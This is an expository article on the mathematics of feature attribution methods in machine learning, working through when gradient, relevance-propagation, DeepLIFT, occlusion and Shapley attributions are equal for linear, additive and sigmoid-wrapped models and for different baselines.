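# When gradient, relevance and Shapley attributions coincide: the models and baselines that make them equal

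## The methods compared and what it means for them to agree

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for its part in one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. The attribution is the list of these numbers. Researchers use attributions to debug models and justify individual decisions, and they have built dozens of methods for computing them. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to the input. Relevance propagation passes the output back through a neural network, layer by layer. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the effect of switching each feature on.

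These methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features matter most, in what order and with what sign. More recently, *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that two explainers of the same model ranked the columns of a relational database differently on some prediction tasks. The methods disagree partly because their definitions differ. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats eight common methods as simple local approximations of the model, which differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure error.

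Knowing when two methods must agree helps explain why their results differ. If a model meets the conditions of an equality theorem and the numbers still differ, someone has made a coding error or used a different baseline. If the model does not meet them, a difference need not signal a mistake. It also helps to know this when methods agree, because agreement is easy to overinterpret. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained small sentiment classifiers on internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. On the linear classifier, three of their methods (SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input) are algebraically equal, so their perfect correlation served only as a sanity check. On a classifier with one hidden layer, the rank correlations among the three ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but the attributions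 poorly tracked the measured effects of intervening on the features.

### The output, the network and the baseline

The model is $f$, its input is $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and the single number to explain is $f(x)$. In a classifier that number is usually a logit, the raw score of a class before a sigmoid or softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Explaining the probability instead can change the attributions. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) considers a logit $x_1+x_2$ followed by a sigmoid, with both features at 0 in the baseline. When $x_1=100$ and $x_2=0$, the paper's method gives $x_1$ a contribution of 0.5 to the probability. When both features equal 100, each gets 0.25, because the probability cannot rise above 1. The contribution of $x_1$ to the logit is 100 in both cases. A theorem about linear models therefore covers this classifier's logit but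 not its probability.

Some of the methods need to look inside the network. A typical unit $j$ adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then applies an activation function $h$:

$$z_j=\sum_i a_i w_{ij}+b_j,\qquad a_j=h(z_j).$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer below (in the first layer, the feature $x_i$ itself), $w_{ij}$ is a weight, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The most common activation function in what follows is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

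Most attributions also need a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features, because few models accept an input with a feature missing. For image networks people often use a black image, and for text models a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the average frequencies of the four letters as the baseline for DNA sequences, or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

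The zero baseline sets every feature to 0, but what that 0 represents depends on preprocessing. In the handwritten-digit images of Shrikumar and colleagues, zero is the background. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) scales the same dataset so that the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. A "zero baseline" on this dataset can therefore be either an image of plain background or a uniform grey one.

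### The definitions

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives at the input,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient's entry for feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. It doesn't use a baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

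Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if feature $i$ were set to zero, assuming the slope at $x$ stays constant along the way. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the formula contains a zero baseline even though the user never chooses one.

Integrated Gradients replaces the single slope by an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

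$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along this line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at sampled points on the line, which the same authors estimate takes 20 to 300 model calls.

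Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give several rules for it; the one that matters here is the epsilon rule. The output unit starts with relevance $f(x)$, and each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to its inputs:

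$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_k a_k w_{kj}+b_j .$$

An input that contributed a large part of $z_j$ receives a large part of $R_j$. The relevance that reaches feature $i$ is its attribution. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ (with $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ counted as 1) keeps the fraction finite when $z_j$ is close to zero. The equality results are for the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

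The bias appears once in the denominator. Ancona and colleagues print it inside the sum in their main text, which read literally would add it once for every input, but the proof in their appendix counts it once, as Bach and colleagues do. The bias also takes a share of the relevance, which no feature receives. Suppose the contributions to a unit sum to 3 and its bias is −1, so that $z_j=2$. With $\varepsilon$ negligible, the inputs together receive $3/2$ of $R_j$, and the bias takes the remaining $-1/2$.

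DeepLIFT comes from the two papers by Shrikumar and colleagues. It runs both the input and the baseline through the network and compares each unit's state in the two runs. Under its Rescale rule, a backward pass computes a multiplier $m_i$ for each unit, starting from 1 at the output:

$$m_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{h(z_j)-h(z'_j)}{z_j-z'_j}\,m_j,\qquad \text{attribution of feature } i=(x_i-x'_i)\,m_i ,$$

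where $z'_j$ is the value of $z_j$ in the baseline run. Ordinary backpropagation has the same structure, with the derivative $h'(z_j)$ where the fraction stands. The fraction is the change in the activation's output over the change in its input, a slope taken across the whole step from baseline to input. When $z_j$ and $z'_j$ nearly coincide, the program falls back on the derivative.

Occlusion needs nothing from inside the model. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone and records the drop in output:

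$$f(x)-f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

The baseline Shapley value also uses only the model's outputs, but many more of them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write $v(S)$ for the output when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With $N$ the set of all $n$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

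$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The formula looks worse than it is. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, and the value for the first feature is

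$$\tfrac12\bigl(f(x_1,x'_2)-f(x'_1,x'_2)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(f(x_1,x_2)-f(x'_1,x_2)\bigr).$$

The second bracket is the occlusion score, so occlusion is equivalent to always switching the feature last. Marginal and conditional SHAP average over orders in the same way, but they fill in absent features by averaging over data instead of using a single baseline.

### Completeness

An attribution is complete when its numbers sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Completeness is the same property as efficiency in the literature on Shapley values and summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT papers. The attribution methods differ in how they treat the baseline and in whether they guarantee completeness.

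| Method | Baseline | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | no |
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | not in general |
| Integrated Gradients | user's choice | yes, under mild smoothness conditions |
| epsilon-LRP | zero, implicitly | not in general, since biases and $\varepsilon$ absorb relevance |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | user's choice | yes, unless the network multiplies units together |
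| Occlusion | user's choice | not in general |
| Baseline Shapley value | user's choice | yes |

Two complete methods can still disagree about every feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so small changes in $x_2$ don't affect the output. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because whichever feature is switched on second produces the whole change, and each is second in one of the two orders. Occlusion gives each feature 1, since zeroing either one makes the minimum zero, and its total of 2 is twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the first two answers "somewhat subjective". That seems right, and so completeness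 alone cannot determine when methods coincide.

### Why the gradient has to be multiplied

The raw gradient is a rate, measured in output per unit of the feature, while the other methods return amounts of output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of capital after ten years, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000, which reverses the gradient's ranking.

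The derivative also depends on the feature's units. If $x_1$ is measured in thousands of dollars, its derivative becomes 1,050, while its contribution is still 105,000. On a linear model, the raw gradient equals the contributions only when every feature with a nonzero weight is exactly 1 above its baseline value. Otherwise, each derivative must be multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline, which is $x_i-x'_i$, or just $x_i$ when the baseline is zero. Software and papers sometimes call both products "gradient times input"; Xie and Al-Moubayed, for instance, use the name for the version that subtracts the baseline.

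In line with this account, the preprint version of *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found consistently strong agreement on tabular data between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and consistently strong disagreement between the raw gradient and either of them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that, on a sufficiently smooth model, any attribution that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.

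Multiplying the gradient by the input can fail to give the change in output from a zero baseline, because the slope at the input may differ from the average slope along the way. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 1, the actual change.

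### Four kinds of agreement

People say that two attribution methods "agree" or "are equivalent" in at least four senses, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Equality at every input means that the two methods return the same numbers for every model in some class, at every input where both are defined. (A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so gradient methods are undefined at a few inputs.) This is the claim in an equality theorem about a model class. It needs a proof and must specify the class and the baseline as well as the methods. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, write that DeepLIFT Rescale is equivalent to gradient times input, without stating any conditions. The propositions of Ancona and colleagues imply this equality for ReLU networks without biases and with a zero baseline. Without those conditions, the two methods can give very different attributions.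 For example, a single ReLU with bias −10, taken from Shrikumar and colleagues, outputs 0.5 when its input is 10.5. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline attributes 0.5 to the input, while gradient times input attributes 10.5.

Equality at one input is much weaker than equality at every input, and it can be an accident. For $f(x)=x^3-2x^2$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give −1 at $x=1$. At $x=2$, gradient times input gives 8 and Integrated Gradients gives 0. Someone who tested only $x=1$ would find a match without learning whether the methods agree elsewhere. Agreement on a thousand test images is less likely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't establish that the methods agree on other images.

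Two attributions may also agree up to a common factor, meaning that one equals the other multiplied by a single number. For $f=x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives each feature $x_1x_2$, while Integrated Gradients gives each feature half of that. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the original LRP rules as equivalent to gradient times input "within a scaling factor", if numerical stabilizers are ignored. Their earlier derivation in *Not Just A Black Box* shows one possible source of such a factor. The attributions scale with the relevance assigned to the output unit at the start of the backward pass, so they match gradient times input exactly only if that relevance equals the unit's activation.

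Two attributions that differ only by a positive factor often look identical as heatmaps, because heatmap software often divides each map by its largest absolute value, as Bach and colleagues do. Before that division, their sums differ by the same factor, so if both attributions are complete for the same baseline and the total is not zero, the factor must be 1. For some classes of function, including positively homogeneous ones, the factor is provably a fixed known number, and dividing by it makes the attributions equal at every input.

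Equal ranking requires only that the features come out in the same order. The lists $(5,3,1)$ and $(100,2,1)$ rank three features identically, but the first feature outweighs the others by far more in the second list. Most empirical work on agreement measures something of this kind. All six metrics in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compare top features, their order or their signs, and none compares magnitudes. Xie and Al-Moubayed's correlations use ranks of absolute values, which ignore sign as well. Attributions can score perfectly on such a metric and still differ by any positive factor, or in no regular way at all, as long as the order is the same.

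Equality at every input is strictly stronger than each of the other three kinds of agreement. A high rank correlation on a trained network therefore does not establish that the network belongs to a class for which equality is proven. A clear difference between the attributions can rule this out, provided they are computed exactly and with the right baseline.

### Two small functions

Two functions of two features are enough to try most of the conditions by hand:

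$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad f_b(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2).$$

Both $f$ and $f_b$ are neural networks with a single unit, whose weights are 1 and −1. They differ only in the bias, which is zero in $f$ and −0.2 in $f_b$. At the input $(2,1)$, $f$ outputs 1 and $f_b$ outputs 0.8. Both output 0 at the zero baseline, so a complete attribution has to sum to 1 for $f$ and to 0.8 for $f_b$. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the unit in $f$ is active from the start, while the unit in $f_b$ stays off for the first fifth of the way.

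## Linear models: every method gives weight times change in input

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b.$$

People usually explain a linear model's prediction by multiplying each weight by the feature's value and looking for the largest products. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science) notes that these products sum to the prediction minus the intercept $b$, and that the implicit baseline is an input with no features. With an explicit baseline $x'$, the product becomes $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) calls this the canonical attribution for a linear model. All the methods defined above except the raw gradient give this attribution.

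### Method by method

The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every input. Gradient times input is therefore $w_ix_i$, which is the weight times the change in input from a baseline of zero.

Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in each input by the average derivative along the straight line from baseline to input. In a linear model, that derivative is $w_i$ everywhere, so the attribution is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$.

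For DeepLIFT Rescale, we can treat the model as a single unit whose activation function is the identity, $h(z)=z$. The fraction in the Rescale rule is then $(z-z')/(z-z')=1$, so the multiplier of feature $i$ is $w_i$. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels.

In epsilon-LRP the output unit starts with relevance $f(x)$ and passes feature $i$ the share

$$R_i=\frac{w_ix_i}{f(x)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(f(x))}\,f(x)\;\longrightarrow\; w_ix_i\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0,$$

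while the bias keeps $b$. The limit has one exception. If $f(x)$ is exactly zero, there is no relevance to pass back, and every feature gets zero. For $x_1-x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, epsilon-LRP gives $(0,0)$, while gradient times input gives $(1,-1)$.

Occlusion subtracts two outputs that differ only in feature $i$, so every other term cancels and $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ remains. The same cancellation happens at each step of the baseline Shapley value. For any set $S$ of features already switched on,

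$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=w_i(x_i-x'_i).$$

The order of switching makes no difference, so the average over orders is this same number. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, state the result from the Shapley side: on a linear model with a zero baseline, occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all produce exact Shapley values. (A baseline averaged over data also fits the formula, with the mean of each feature as $x'_i$.)

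Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP match the other methods only when those methods also use a zero baseline, and where zero falls can depend on the units. Suppose a model adds 2 points per degree Celsius, the temperature is 20 °C and the baseline is 10 °C. The contribution is 20 points. In Fahrenheit the weight is about 1.11 and the temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, so the contribution is still 20. Gradient times input gives 40 in Celsius and about 75.6 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is colder than 0 °C. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms, affine scale invariance, requires attributions to stay the same when the unit and zero point change in this way.

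### Weights and contributions

As shown earlier, the raw gradient and the contributions rank the two investments in opposite orders in the model of Ancona and colleagues, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. (The paper prints the second contribution as 1,000, but it must be 10,000 to give the paper's total of 115,000.) Occlusion gives the same contributions, because removing the first investment reduces the capital from 115,000 to 10,000. The Shapley value also gives the same contributions, because the first investment adds 105,000 whether it comes first or second.

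The ranking can reverse again with another baseline. If the baseline is an investor who put 99,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, each amount is 1,000 dollars above its baseline. The contributions are then 1,050 and 10,000, and the second investment ranks first again. Every method that accepts a baseline gives these numbers, so the user's choice of baseline can determine which feature looks most important even when the methods agree.

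Ancona and colleagues call the weights a local attribution and the products a global one, since an investor would use the weights to decide where to put the next dollar and the products to see where the existing capital came from. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small and measured the shift in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The raw weights of their linear classifier correlated with the signed shift at 0.41, and the products, averaged over examples, at −0.05. The products correlated better with the absolute size of the shift, at 0.26 against 0.10 for the weights. The weights' advantage on the signed shift is not surprising, because a weight describes the effect of increasing a feature.

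### Sensitivity-n and the converse claim

So linearity is sufficient for agreement. In their 2017 paper, Ancona and colleagues also argue that it is necessary, using a property they call Sensitivity-$n$. An attribution $R$ satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with every feature in }S\text{ set to }0).$$

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Sensitivity-$N$, where $N$ is the total number of features, is completeness with a zero baseline. On a linear model with that baseline, the total attribution to any feature subset $S$ and the change in output from setting those features to zero both equal the sum of $w_ix_i$ over $S$, so all the methods satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$.

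For other models, the requirements for different $n$ can conflict. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, Sensitivity-1 requires the occlusion scores $(1,1)$, which sum to 2, but Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1, so no attribution can satisfy both.

According to Proposition 4 of the paper, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT Rescale and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the inputs of the task, in which case the methods are equivalent. The "only if" half is false, but the "if" half is correct apart from the exact zeros of epsilon-LRP.

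A counterexample is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

with a zero baseline. This function is not linear if the inputs can have either sign: it is 0 at $(-1,0)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$, and a linear function would have to equal one half at the midpoint, where $f$ is 0. Yet every method gives feature $i$ the attribution $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. If $x_i$ is positive, its derivative is 1 at the input and all along the line from zero, and the slope DeepLIFT uses, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)/x_i$, is also 1. If $x_i$ is negative, all of these are 0. Epsilon-LRP passes each ReLU its own output as relevance, and the ReLU hands all of it to its only input. Setting $x_i$ to zero removes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ from the output whatever the other feature is, which settles occlusion and the Shapley value. At $(2,-1)$, for instance, every method gives $(2,0)$. The output falls by 2 when $x_1$ is set to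 zero, by 0 when $x_2$ is, and by 2 when both are, so Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 both hold.

The proof goes wrong at its first step. Ancona and colleagues assume a model that is not linear and infer that it must have two features $i$ and $j$ for which

$$f(x)-f(x_{i,j\to0})\;\neq\;\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{i\to0})\bigr)+\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{j\to0})\bigr),$$

where the subscripts mark the features set to zero. If such a pair exists, the rest follows, since Sensitivity-1 fixes both attributions and Sensitivity-2 then demands a different sum. But the inequality describes an interaction between two features, and a function can bend without having any. In the counterexample both sides equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at every input.

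### The exact class

A repaired proposition needs a wider class than the linear models. Suppose some method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$, at every input. Apply the property to all $N$ features, then to all except feature $i$:

$$\sum_{j}R_j=f(x)-f(0),\qquad \sum_{j\neq i}R_j=f(x)-f(0,\dots,x_i,\dots,0).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$R_i=f(0,\dots,x_i,\dots,0)-f(0).$$

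The right-hand side depends on $x_i$ alone, so we can call it $g_i(x_i)$. Substituting it into the first equation gives $f(x)=f(0)+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$. The model must therefore be a constant plus one function per feature, and each attribution must equal that feature's function.

Now let the method be gradient times input. Its attribution is $x_i\,g_i'(x_i)$, so each function has to satisfy $t\,g_i'(t)=g_i(t)$. The derivative of $g_i(t)/t$ is

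$$\frac{t\,g_i'(t)-g_i(t)}{t^2}=0,$$

and therefore $g_i(t)/t$ is constant for positive $t$ and constant for negative $t$, though the two constants may differ. (This assumes that $f$ is continuous and that each $g_i$ has a derivative except at isolated points, as in any ReLU network.) The class is

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i),\qquad g_i(t)=\begin{cases}p_i\,t & t\ge0\\ q_i\,t & t<0.\end{cases}$$

A linear model has $p_i=q_i$. A ReLU has slopes 1 and 0, and the absolute value has slopes 1 and −1.

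Conversely, the four methods agree for every function in the class. The line from zero to $x_i$ never crosses zero, so the derivative is constant along it and Integrated Gradients gives $g_i(x_i)$, as gradient times input does. Occlusion and the Shapley value also give $g_i(x_i)$ because the features don't interact.

DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP need one more condition, because they depend on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for slopes taken across a finite step. A sufficient condition is that the network computes each term separately, as $p_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-q_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$.

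The methods all agree only if the bend is exactly at the baseline. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at the input $(2,1)$, gradient times input and epsilon-LRP give $x_1$ an attribution of 2, while the other methods give 1. The methods also disagree on smooth curves such as $x_1^2$, where gradient times input gives $2x_1^2$, twice the actual change. Several of the other methods still agree with each other on additive models in general.

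Despite its error, Proposition 4 is based on a correct idea, that one number per feature can't capture interactions. A model with any interaction is not additive, so it can't get a perfect score on every Sensitivity-$n$ test. But a perfect score would show only that the model is additive, not that it is linear.

### A linear score passed through one nonlinearity

Logistic regression computes a linear score $s=w\cdot x+b$ and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is the logit, or log-odds, and all the results above for linear models apply to it. The methods no longer all agree when they are applied to the probability.

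Let $h$ be any smooth function applied to the score, and let $s'$ be the score at the baseline. Along the straight line the score moves from $s'$ to $s$ at a constant rate, and the derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ times $h'$ at the current score. Integrating gives

$$w_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1h'\bigl(s'+\alpha(s-s')\bigr)\,d\alpha
= w_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{h(s)-h(s')}{s-s'}.$$

The fraction is the slope in the Rescale rule, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale are equal for every input and baseline. (If $s=s'$, both use $h'(s)$ instead.) *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the two methods as converging in the limit of small input increments, but when the only nonlinearity is at the end, they are equal for increments of any size.

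Gradient times input gives $w_ix_i\,h'(s)$. This is proportional to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, because the two differ only by a factor shared by all features. Epsilon-LRP gives $w_ix_i\,h(s)/s$, which is proportional to both for the same reason.

Take $w=(2,1)$ with no bias and a zero baseline. At $x=(1,1)$ the logit is 3, and every method splits it into 2 and 1. The probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.9526. At $x=(5,5)$ the logit is 15 and splits into 10 and 5, while the probability is almost exactly 1. The attributions of the probability are:

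| Method | At (1, 1) | At (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale | 0.3017, 0.1509 | 0.3333, 0.1667 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 0.3012, 0.1514 | 0.2533, 0.2467 |
| Occlusion | 0.2215, 0.0718 | 0.0067, 0.00005 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0904, 0.0452 | 0.000003, 0.0000015 |
| epsilon-LRP | 0.6350, 0.3175 | 0.6667, 0.3333 |

At $(1,1)$ the Shapley values match Integrated Gradients to two decimals, although they are calculated differently. The first feature raises the probability from 0.5 to $\sigma(2)=0.8808$ if it is switched on first, and from $\sigma(1)=0.7311$ to 0.9526 if it is switched on second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two rises, 0.3012. At $(5,5)$ either feature alone nearly saturates the sigmoid, so whichever is switched on first accounts for almost all of the increase. The two features' Shapley values are therefore nearly equal, despite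 the 2:1 ratio in the logit.

Gradient times input keeps the 2:1 ratio but loses the scale. Its total is about 30% of the actual change at $(1,1)$ and about 0.001% at $(5,5)$, so its values are not comparable between inputs. This also happens in deep networks. Unofficial Google Data Science describes an image classifier that gave "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961, while gradient times input summed to 0.000046.

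Epsilon-LRP errs in the other direction, because it distributes the whole probability instead of the change from 0.5. A bias can make the error much larger. With $b=-2.9$ and $x=(1,1)$, the score is 0.1 and the probability is 0.525, but epsilon-LRP assigns the features about 10.5 and 5.25. This happens because the ratio $\sigma(s)/s$ grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues suspected this ratio was the cause when they found that epsilon-LRP gave no meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid activations.

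Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with a cube in place of the sigmoid. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, and the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Gradient times input gives 540 and 108, three times Integrated Gradients. With a square instead of a cube, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give 30 and 6, so a nonlinearity does not guarantee that these two methods differ.

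### What the sigmoid can reorder

With a single baseline, the sigmoid can't change the sign of a Shapley value. A feature that raises the logit raises the probability no matter what order the features are switched in, so its average effect, the Shapley value, is positive. For a similar reason, a feature with a larger signed contribution to the logit also has a larger signed Shapley value for the probability.

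Rankings by absolute size are less reliable. Suppose three features contribute 2, −1.9 and 10 to a logit whose baseline value is 2. The Shapley values for the probability are about 0.095, −0.134 and 0.158, so the second feature ranks above the first. Integrated Gradients gives 0.0236, −0.0224 and 0.118. It always preserves the order because it multiplies every contribution by the same positive factor.

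When absent features are averaged over data, even the signs of the Shapley values can differ between the score and the probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies logistic and probit regression (which uses the normal distribution's cumulative curve instead of the sigmoid) with two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are at their means, their Shapley values for the score are zero, but their Shapley values for the probability are both positive if the intercept is positive. In a probit model with intercept 1, both weights equal to 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the paper's formulas give about 0.135 and 0.048 for the probability. These values are positive because the curve flattens as the score rises above zero, so random variation around a positive score lowers the expected probability, and learning a feature's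 value removes its share of that variation.

*How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page in the SHAP documentation, gives an example in which two features swap order of importance when the model's score is converted to a probability. The score is 1 if feature A is positive, plus 100 if feature B exceeds 1.5. For an input with both features at zero and 500 random inputs as background, the Shapley values are −0.506 for A and −6 for B on the score, and −0.113 and −0.027 on the probability. B exceeds its threshold in only 6% of the background inputs. The jump of 100 outweighs this rarity in the score, but not in the probability, which cannot exceed 1.

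The documentation lets users choose which output to explain, since log-odds measure evidence but some people care only about changes in probability. For comparing attribution methods on a linear classifier, though, the logit is the better target, because any disagreement there points to a baseline mismatch, a bug, or epsilon-LRP at a score of exactly zero.

The logit can also be computed when a model returns only probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that return a decision in a single pass, and converts each probability to log-odds first. In its example of a medical triage note with two redundant warning signs, deleting one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. To avoid infinite values, the method keeps probabilities at least $10^{-4}$ away from 0 and 1, which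 caps the log-odds at about 9.2 in either direction. The logit at $(5,5)$ in the example above is 15, so clipping would bring back some of the saturation.

In a softmax classifier with more than two classes, adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two linear classifiers can therefore make identical predictions even if one has weights on feature $i$ that are larger by a constant $u_i$ for every class. The feature's attribution for each logit then differs by $u_i(x_i-x'_i)$ between the two classifiers. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's mean contribution across all classes, which cancels this difference. With two classes, the result is half the feature's contribution to the log-odds.

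## Averaging over data: mean baselines and independent features

No single value of a feature such as age, income or blood pressure obviously means "absent". SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) averages the model's output over the data instead of choosing one.

There are two ways to take the average. Let $X$ be a random row of the data, $S$ the set of present features and $\bar S$ the rest. The two value functions are

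$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Marginal SHAP averages over the absent features' distribution in the whole dataset, while conditional SHAP averages over their distribution given the features that are present. Suppose the features are height and weight, and only height is present, with a value of 2 metres. Marginal SHAP combines this height with the weight of everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kilograms. Conditional SHAP uses only the weights of people who are 2 metres tall. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. In both, the attributions sum to $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)]$, the output minus the average output.

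The marginal value function is the average of single-baseline value functions, one for each row of the data. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so marginal SHAP equals the average of the baseline Shapley values computed with each row as the baseline. A mean-baseline method instead averages the rows first, into one artificial input, and computes attributions once with that input as the baseline, which can give a different result.

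### The linear formula does not need independence

For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and intercept $b$,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\,\mathbb E[X_j].$$

Switching on feature $i$ replaces $\mathbb E[X_i]$ with $x_i$, whatever $S$ is, so the Shapley value is

$$w_i\bigl(x_i-\mathbb E[X_i]\bigr).$$

This is the gradient times the distance from the mean. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale and occlusion give the same value when the baseline is the mean, by the fixed-baseline result for linear models. The derivation does not assume that the features are independent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the features are correlated.

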